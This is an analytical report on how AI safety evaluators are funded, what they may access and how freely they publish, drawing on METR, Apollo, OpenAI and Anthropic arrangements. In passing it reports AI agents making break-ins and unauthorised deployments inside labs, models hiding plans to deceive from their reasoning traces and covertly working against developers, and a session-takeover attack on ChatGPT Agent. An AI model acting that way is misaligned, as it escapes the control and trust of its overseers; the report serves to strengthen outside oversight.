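Donations to METR have grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors, as part of $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. METR received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's *Updates* list incident investigations, risk assessments and tests of monitoring systems among the work these commitments will fund. The field had less money when Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient in July 2025, but METR's success doesn't make funding more predictable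 for other organisations.

A donor usually has no model to sell, but can still influence an evaluator that depends on it. METR names more than a dozen supporters, including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds benchmarks, depends much more on a single donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants totalling about $48 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That is roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also gave startup funding to the evaluator Apollo Research (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Evaluators that share a funder may come to share its ideas about which dangers matter, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators with different funders.

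Many of the field's donors give because they fear a catastrophe from AI, so evaluators could have an incentive to find danger. METR's record doesn't suggest a strong bias toward finding it, since METR twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low or very low.

A less direct tie caused a public controversy in September 2026. The writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares connected with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to a foundation and bring "no personal benefit", and Coefficient Giving's chief executive denied that the organisation had received them. METR's list of supporters includes neither Coefficient Giving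 nor Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete.

The alleged funding route to METR is therefore unproven. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the foundation's holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. A verdict that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would cost the foundation up to $77 million, more than METR raised in six months. But that loss would affect METR only if the foundation funded METR and let the loss influence its grants, and Protos offers no evidence of that.

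Publicly funded evaluators aren't paid by the developer, but they still depend on it for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both government institutes as voluntary. CAISI still found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on websites for its users. By combining them with another kind of attack, it could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI publicised the finding as an example of useful cooperation, so a voluntary arrangement can produce unwelcome results when the developer can fix the problem. A state evaluator's government may also want domestic companies to prosper and foreign rivals to look worse, so CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek deserves the same careful reading as a developer's test of a competitor.

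### Investors, customers and possible buyers

Apollo Research changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in January 2026. It says it did so because demand for its work was growing faster than a nonprofit could serve (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised venture capital, mainly to build products that monitor AI agents, and set up a separate arm to develop those products. It wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, including the developers it evaluates.

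That is close to the position of an auditor that also sells consulting. Apollo's published norms exclude grants and investments from a developer under evaluation, but a software sale is neither. As a safeguard, Apollo reserves one of its three board seats, and a second once the board has six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. Kokotajlo is the first of these directors. A single independent director can question a deal or object to it, but can't outvote the other two.

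A developer might also buy its evaluator. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, was one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Turning down so much money is some evidence that Goodfire's owners value their independence, but it doesn't rule out a later sale. If a harsh public report lowered the chance of a future $5 billion sale by one percentage point, it would cost the owners an expected $50 million. No evaluation fee is likely to matter as much. But such a report might also raise the sale price by proving that the firm can find serious faults.

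ITPro reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Researchers who want to repair a model have good reason to want accurate findings, so Goodfire's ties to OpenAI matter less for that work than they would if the public treated its published findings as an outside verdict on whether OpenAI's models are safe.

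### Shares, jobs and friendships

Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators recruited from AI companies may still hold shares in their former employers, because they often have to wait before they can sell. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it. Such a rule works for shares because they are easy to identify, but personal ties are harder to define. METR disclosed that some people directly involved in one project had close relationships with AI company staff. METR also works in a research centre that hosts employees of AI companies. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

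Excluding everyone with such ties would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, thinks that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. Under its new conflict policy, METR weighs "required skills and potential bias" against each other. In the earlier examples, a pass from an honest but rushed evaluator was worth about as little as one from an evaluator that slanted its verdicts, so replacing biased experts with unbiased but less skilled people could achieve almost nothing.

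An evaluator's staff also have a stake if they hope to work for a developer they assess. A cooling-off period requires people who leave an evaluator to wait before they join a developer it has assessed, but a short wait removes little of the temptation to favor that developer. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a permanent pay rise is worth nine times its yearly amount if it starts next year and 8.1 times if it starts a year later, so the extra year removes only a tenth of the reward. The wait is a stronger deterrent if the developer won't hold the job open.

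A one-year wait before moving from a developer to an evaluator might give people time to sell their shares. It would also leave their knowledge of the developer's systems a year out of date, and that knowledge may be the main reason to hire them.

### Benchmarks and the companies they rank

Some evaluators measure what models can do rather than how dangerous they are, and developers can use a good ranking to sell their models. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Its investors will want it to keep growing, and the effect on its rankings may depend on whether it earns its money from developers or from the businesses that choose between their models.

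Epoch AI's clients have included AI developers. It worked with OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In 2026 it audited the benchmark's data for OpenAI and, separately, evaluated a Google DeepMind system on the benchmark. OpenAI therefore helped to create a test that Epoch uses to measure OpenAI's competitors. Epoch promises to disclose sponsorship and access to data, and lists full editorial independence among its criteria for choosing partners. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidising its clients. It also owns some AI and semiconductor shares, which give it a small financial stake in the industry as a whole.

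A sponsor would find it difficult to influence the marking of a mathematics problem with a clearly right or wrong answer, but it could gain more by seeing the problems in advance. For example, a model might solve half of the problems in a benchmark until its developer trains it on 80% of them, after which it solves 90% of those. It would then score 82% on the benchmark, but still about 50% on problems that nobody at the developer has seen. A test of 50 unseen problems would easily reveal this 32-point gap but could miss a five-point one, because chance alone would typically move the score by about seven points.

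Influence over what a benchmark measures can be hard to detect. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when they take money from developers or sell them services. It also simulates a market over 40 monthly rounds, with six developers, one evaluator, funders, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of customers. Each developer's model has abilities in six areas, such as reasoning, coding and safety. A benchmark gives each area a weight, customers have their own weights, and developers decide where to invest partly by learning what raises their scores.

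Benchmark scores and customer satisfaction can diverge when the benchmark and customers weight areas differently. In a simplified example, a model has 90 points for reasoning and 50 for safety. If the benchmark weights reasoning at 70% and safety at 30%, the model scores 78. For customers who weight reasoning at 40% and safety at 60%, it is worth 66, which is 12 points less. Five more points of reasoning would widen the gap, raising the score by 3.5 but the value to customers by only 2. A sponsor whose models are good at reasoning would benefit from the benchmark's weights even if the evaluator marked every answer honestly.

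Dave and colleagues compare benchmarks that publish their questions and weights with benchmarks that withhold some of them. Secrecy narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on how the hidden part changed the credit for each ability. Keeping questions private may therefore not be enough to make a ranking useful to customers. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if somebody else paid the evaluator.

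The result also comes from a simulated market. Dave and colleagues set the customers' weights by hand and built in a mismatch between what benchmarks reward and what customers need, so the gap follows partly from their assumptions. In some runs, language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator, but these runs were too few to support firm statistical conclusions. Dave and colleagues offer the findings as hypotheses to test on real benchmarks.

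### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million based on the 2025 figures in the proposal. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. Evaluators could work with the same developer only for a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference.

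Five developers paying $30 million each would provide $150 million a year, enough to support several substantial organisations. But pooling the money does less for independence than one might expect if developers can stop paying. Suppose five developers supply equal shares of an evaluator's income, either directly or through a fund that spreads any loss evenly. With the same 10% chance of exposure as before, a false pass costs the evaluator 10% of its future income on average, and it prefers an honest fail only if that costs less:

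| How developers pay | Income lost if one stops paying | Chance that it stops after a fail | Average cost of an honest fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Through a voluntary fund | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Through a compulsory levy | None, since it can't stop | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the voluntary fund helps only because a developer is less likely to leave it than to drop one evaluator. Leaving would mean publicly abandoning the whole system, whereas a developer can drop an evaluator by letting a contract expire. The 25% is a guess, and it would be higher if several developers threatened to leave together. A mandatory government levy would remove that threat.

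The choice of evaluators could still favour developers. Developers who contribute to the fund compete with one another, but they all benefit if it approves lenient evaluators, and an administrator worried about next year's contributions might do so. Koivula and Tlaie want industry, academics and nonprofits to help write the eligibility rules, which reduces this risk but also gives developers a say in who may test them. In Gujarat, payment from a central pool came with random assignment and repeat checks. An AI fund could copy this, but with regular rotation it would soon run out of evaluators, because few are qualified for any one specialist task.

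Even a compulsory levy with random assignment would not guarantee the evaluator access to the model. A developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could pay the levy but still deliver the model late and answer questions slowly. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that evaluators need sufficient access as well as money. The fund can guarantee that access only if a law or a binding agreement obliges developers to provide it.

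## What AI evaluators are allowed to see

The developer usually decides how much of its system an outside evaluator may examine. That decision affects the credibility of the evaluator's verdict because it limits which dangers the evaluator can find. It also gives the evaluator something to lose, since the developer can withdraw access.

### What a pass is worth when access is limited

As before, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Suppose that half of the dangerous ones reveal the danger when someone questions the public version, and the other half misbehave only when the developer's own staff use them for internal work. An honest evaluator with full access catches 90% of both kinds. An honest evaluator that can only question the public version also catches 90% of the first kind, but it can't tell the second kind from safe models, so it passes 90% of the second kind, the same share as for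 safe models. In total it passes 720 safe models and 100 dangerous ones, so a model that passes has a 12.2% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2.7% when the evaluator has full access.

More testing hardly helps if evaluators see only the public version. A second independent pass, which lowered the 2.7% to 0.3% in the earlier example, would lower the 12.2% only to 11.2%, and no number of further passes could bring it below 11.1%. When several honest evaluators have the same narrow access, those after the first add almost nothing, even if they all agree.

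Deep access can make up for a good deal of bias. Suppose an evaluator with full access changes some of its fails to passes to stay on good terms with the developer. In this example, it could change 47% of its fails before its passes became as weak as evidence of safety as those of the honest outside evaluator. If only one dangerous model in ten hid its danger from the public, the limit would be 9%. Whether access is worth some loss of independence therefore depends on where the danger appears. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during the developers' own tests, where nobody testing a public model could have seen them.

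The threat of losing access also affects some evaluators more than others. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the study of the Hugging Face break-in, complains that METR's and Redwood's access to future incidents depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Buck Shlegeris says that exclusion by the developers would be a pity for Redwood but wouldn't threaten its existence, because Redwood doesn't rely much on official relationships with them. Exclusion could threaten the existence of an evaluator that specialises in work inside the companies.

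### From the public model to the staff

Anyone can test a public model, including evaluators the developer would never invite. Such a test can prove that a product does something dangerous, such as explaining how to make a poison when a user presents the request as fiction. But a test that finds nothing doesn't rule out a dangerous ability in the model, because the safeguards may have blocked the answer.

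An evaluator that tests a model before release also needs to know whether it has the version customers will get. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer could swap versions between the test and the release. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the developer built it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch.

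A version of the model without safeguards shows what an attacker could get by breaking them. An evaluator that has both versions can also measure how much the safeguards help. Some evaluators also want to train the model further, as an attacker might. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, after OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, the group that later became METR thought it couldn't reliably judge the model's risky abilities without training it further and having access to the final version. But tests of ability don't show whether a model that can help with an attack would start one unasked.

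An evaluator can study rare answers more easily if it sees the probability the model assigns to each possible next word fragment. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator that only reads the answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

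Reasoning traces help an evaluator tell a mistake from a deliberate evasion. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their reasoning traces. A plan to deceive in a trace is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that there is no problem, since training may have taught the model to leave such plans out.

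Training data and checkpoints can reveal where a behaviour came from. Bucknall and colleagues mention GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. The drawing looks less impressive given that the training data may have contained many similar ones. The same doubt applies to good behaviour. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests whether models resist being switched off, as saying that only training data and logs can establish whether a developer trained its model to do well on such a test.

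Developers may prefer to answer narrow questions about their data, such as whether it contains a certain text. Evaluators can find a copyrighted book this way, but they won't find harmful material that nobody thought to ask about.

Evaluators need internal records and unreleased models to see what is happening inside a company. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a project separate from the embedded evaluations that began in October 2026. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace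 had not changed apart from one jump. Access therefore changed the conclusion, and the result is more believable because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Some of the internal evidence was weak. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without the model. Interviews are more useful for finding what to investigate than for measuring productivity.

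Investigators need several kinds of access to find the cause of an incident. METR wants to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). With only the transcripts, an investigator could describe what the agents did but couldn't test an explanation of why.

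### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. The evaluators can therefore come across problems they wouldn't have known to ask about, by reading and talking to people as an employee would.

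Reuters and UA.News differ on how customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are protected. Reuters lists all three as off limits, while UA.News reports that Anthropic may remove them from METR's published reports, which would leave METR free to see them. The difference matters most for architecture, a model's internal design, because knowing it can help an evaluator work out why the model behaves as it does.

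Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators on the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those on the third have access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's. METR is the only evaluator on the third tier. SecureBio is on the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

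Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio something to gain from a review that Anthropic likes. Anthropic could reduce this incentive by announcing beforehand what an evaluator must do to earn these privileges, with criteria such as security and accuracy that don't depend on the findings.

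In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had compared its scheme to the way resident examiners supervise large banks, and Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners.

Six people may be enough to find a serious problem, even though they can't read every record. If one record in 1,000 shows the problem, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Six people who each read 100 short records a day would finish in a week. If only one record in a million shows the problem, they would need to read three million for the same chance, and Krell's objection is right. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators draw the sample themselves. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI selected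 the first 285 or so records, and a larger sample can't correct for a selection that leaves out the worst cases. The freedom to search may therefore help METR more than several extra staff would.

### OpenAI's four pilots

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. Each of the four organisations has its own task, and OpenAI provides the material it considers necessary for that task. The table draws on the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes at length, on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

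| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, available reasoning traces, monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
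| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documentation |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is nearly 30 times the human labour that went into the six-day Hugging Face investigation. But their access covers only the claims, models and periods the two sides have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, though it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will find that promise hard to check, because it would have to see the withheld material to know why OpenAI withheld it.

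OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR.

Transluce's pilot assessment of OpenAI's models lasts six weeks, beginning in early December. At least one of the models is for internal use only. Transluce can bring some of its own tests and ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides on each request, and Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives, and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled its terms, so Transluce may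 well be writing its report on the pilot while it negotiates the next assessment.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed in October (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Ideally, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. There is only a preliminary agreement for a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

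In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the pilot falls short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators examine and gives them very different amounts of time and access. Mowshowitz shares the complaint but is glad the agreements exist.

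OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The lack of an accepted industry standard doesn't answer the complaint, because Altman's own promise was a standard, and Anthropic had come close to meeting it a month earlier.

The narrow scope is less suspicious because OpenAI doesn't seem to have steered the evaluators towards harmless subjects. The pilots cover covert subversion and failures in its largest training run, and bad findings on either could embarrass the company. Still, the four pilots can't support a general verdict. Even if all of them find nothing wrong, they will have covered only certain models, tests and training runs, and a problem elsewhere in the company could remain undiscovered.

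### The dismissals at OpenAI

About six weeks before OpenAI announced the pilots, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni, who denied sharing any intellectual property, wrote that OpenAI complained in the exit call about "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

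Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get that access removed afterwards.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three fired researchers had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. METR declined to comment.

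The published statements are too vague to settle who is right. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could lead employees to tell evaluators less, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same.

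Suppose 20 employees know about a problem, and each has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If the evaluator can talk to all of them, it has an 88% chance of hearing about the problem. If the developer approves only three of the 20 as contacts, the chance is 27%. If fear for their jobs cuts each employee's chance of speaking from 10% to 2%, the evaluator's chance falls to 33% with access to all 20 employees and to 6% with access to three.

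The dismissed employees asked OpenAI to state how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess the limits. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sees clear and good rules on this as an early test of OpenAI's sincerity. A list of approved contacts is clear and protects the people on it, but it gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic encourages employees to treat METR's staff like colleagues, which could protect many more people if employees believe the encouragement.

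### Scoring what the developer won't show

An evaluator that can't see something has to decide what to report about it. Shlegeris describes this as a choice between getting the incentives right and being accurate. If the evaluator uses its best guess, a developer whose practices are worse than that guess gets a better score by refusing access. If the evaluator assumes the worst, developers have a reason to grant access, but the scores are no longer the evaluator's best estimates.

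A version of the earlier disclosure game shows how developers with poor security can gain by refusing evaluators access. Suppose 100 developers have true security scores from 1 to 5, with 20 at each score. Half of those at each score must refuse access for good reasons, such as a legal duty to protect customers, and the other half choose whichever option gives them the higher score. The evaluator's best guess for a developer that refuses is then about 2.6. Of the developers that are free to choose, the 20 with a true score of 1 or 2 refuse, and on average they receive about one point more than their true scores.

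If the evaluator instead gives a 1 to every developer that refuses, the 50 that are free to choose gain nothing by hiding, so all of them can open their records. The other 50 still have to refuse, and they get a 1 although their true average is 3. The evaluator may realise this, but if it raised the score for refusing to 3, the weak developers would start hiding again.

Assuming the worst about what a developer hasn't disclosed can also damage the evaluator's reputation. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers on safety, at first gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. Of all readers, a developer's own employees are the most likely to notice such an error, and they may also have the most influence over the developer's practices.

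The evaluator can avoid part of the dilemma by publishing its best estimate and a list of what the developer refused to show, much as Transluce intends to do. It then doesn't have to report a score it doesn't believe, and a regulator or large customer can penalise the refusal. If nobody does, the developer has as much reason to refuse as before.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would get the result of an expensive training run and could remove the model's safeguards. Training data may include private information that the developer can't legally share. Details of the safeguards would help anyone who wanted to break them. But Bucknall and colleagues also list less respectable motives, such as avoiding liability for using copyrighted material. A developer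 with either kind of motive can cite security or confidentiality when refusing access, so an outsider often can't tell which kind is behind the refusal.

Evaluators also need to protect their test questions, because a developer can record any questions sent to a model on its computers and train later models on them. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, while the benchmark's makers held back their most closely guarded questions. Leaked questions about cyberattacks or weapons could also help someone carry out an attack.

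Bucknall and colleagues call this the problem of mutual privacy. Let *P*<sub>D</sub> be the information that the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>D</sub> be the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

*P*<sub>D</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>D</sub> ≠ ∅

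which means that each side needs something that the other wants to hide. For example, an evaluator may need a model without safeguards, and the developer may want to watch what the evaluator does with it. Bucknall and colleagues find that existing methods of giving access seldom consider the evaluator's privacy.

Some tests could run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer loads its encrypted model, the evaluator loads its encrypted questions, and a program that both have inspected runs the test and releases only the score. The hardware can also certify a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, so the evaluator can later check whether the developer released the same version.

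Another method, a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof, could let a developer prove that a particular model produced a score without revealing the model. For a large model, the proof takes far more computing than the test itself. Both methods suit a fixed list of questions better than an investigation in which each question depends on the last answer, and neither can protect an interview.

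Investigations inside a company usually rely on simpler protections. When METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring in summer 2026, OpenAI had them accompanied on site and lent them devices that never left the premises, according to Channel NewsAsia. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only certain METR staff may see. Restricting access within the staff limits the damage that one careless or dishonest person can do, but it also means that fewer colleagues can check an evaluator's conclusions.

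Giving evaluators a company laptop protects the developer's secrets, but the developer can then usually record which files they open. A developer that knows what an evaluator is investigating can prepare its answers or warn the staff involved. The developer could instead let a third party keep those records and open them only when someone has reason to suspect a leak.

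## Who controls what AI evaluators publish

If a developer decides which findings are published, the public can get a false picture even when the evaluator saw everything it needed and judged it honestly. Between late 2025 and late 2026, some developers gave up control over evaluators' conclusions but kept control over much of the evidence behind them.

### When the developer blocks every fail

Suppose an outside evaluator runs the honest test on 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous. Each developer can veto publication, and does so whenever its model fails. The public then sees 740 passes, 20 of them for dangerous models. A model with a published pass has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, the same as it would without the veto. But the published reports are misleading as a collection because they include no fails. Someone who reads them all may conclude that about 3% of models are dangerous,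 when the true figure is 20%.

The other 260 models have no report. An audience that knows the evaluator tested all 1,000 can work out that a missing report means a fail, by the same reasoning as in unravelling. It will then put the chance of danger at 69%, just as if it had read the fail. But if the audience thinks that only half of models are tested, the failed ones are hidden among many that nobody examined:

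| Share of models tested | Models without a report | Dangerous ones among them | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 260 | 180 | 69% |
| Half | 630 | 190 | 30% |
| One in ten | 926 | 198 | 21% |

When tests are rare, a developer that blocks publication of a failing result looks almost the same to outsiders as one whose model was never tested. A veto over publication therefore helps a developer most when nobody knows the test took place. An evaluator can remove much of that advantage by announcing the assessment before it starts, naming the model and giving a date for the report. Readers will then notice if no report appears, and the announcement reveals nothing about the model's design.

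The announcement doesn't restore all the information lost when a report goes unpublished. Some assessments are never finished for innocent reasons, such as illness or a computer system that never worked. If that happens to one announced assessment in five, regardless of what the result would have been, a missing report means a 45% chance of danger instead of 69%. The audience also doesn't learn about any fault the assessment found, so customers can't protect themselves against it. A regulator that must give reasons for its decisions may find it hard to justify acting because a report is missing.

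A veto makes published passes less reliable if the developer can use it on several evaluators. A developer that secretly engages three honest evaluators and publishes one pass if it gets any might as well secretly run its own test three times. If the evaluators make independent errors, the chance that the system is dangerous despite the published pass is 6.4%. Readers need to know about all three assessments, so announcing only the one that passed wouldn't help.

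### From written approval to silent exit

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. An evaluator could use its work in research publications if the use was noncommercial, disclosed no confidential information without permission, and had OpenAI's prior written approval. OpenAI said it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and cited reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after such a review. But the excerpts place no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval.

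The definition of confidential information gave OpenAI further control because it included anything an evaluator created or discovered by using a model that was still unreleased on the proposed publication date. If an evaluator found a serious danger and OpenAI shelved the model in response, the finding would stay confidential, even though other developers might be building something similar. One excerpt was more generous, ending confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets and exempting noncommercial research on the publicly available version of the technology.

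A developer's right to approve a report can affect its content even if the developer never refuses approval. Evaluators who know they need approval have a reason to write something the developer will accept. Readers see only the final version, so they can't tell whether the developer approved the first draft or a later one.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026, dropped this requirement for the public report. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report without needing anyone's approval. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised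 deployments, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. No company could veto this conclusion, which the companies would have been unlikely to publicise themselves.

But any company could have left the exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company could keep a failing result hidden this way only because nobody announced the participants in advance. If eight companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst problems left, a report on the other six could be accurate about each of them and still make the industry look safer than it is.

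The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgement subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR accepted these terms partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims because it considered them "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". METR stands by its conclusions and says it never designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It also says it had more access and editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind, and it wants clearer standards next time for what evaluators and the public get to see.

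Evaluators should leave out claims they can't defend, but they may demand more proof for claims that would offend their host. Suppose an evaluator has 20 flattering and 20 unflattering claims, and its confidence in each kind is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If it publishes flattering claims when it is at least 60% sure and unflattering ones only when it is at least 80% sure, its report will contain 16 flattering claims and eight unflattering ones. The evaluator could defend every claim, but the report would favor the host. METR's overall conclusion is less exposed to this bias than the details of its report, because METR could take the omitted claims into account when it judged the risk.

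METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Buck Shlegeris sees this as a choice between pressuring companies to behave better and learning how large the overall risk is. Comparisons serve the first aim, but they also give companies more to lose by sharing information, which hinders the second. Anonymity, however, weakens the pressure on a company at fault, because readers who learn only that one of four companies monitors its agents badly will spread their suspicion evenly over all four.

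### Anthropic's redactions in 2026

When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, it read the unredacted text and reported that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. Readers who trusted METR could therefore assume that nothing in the redacted passages changed the argument.

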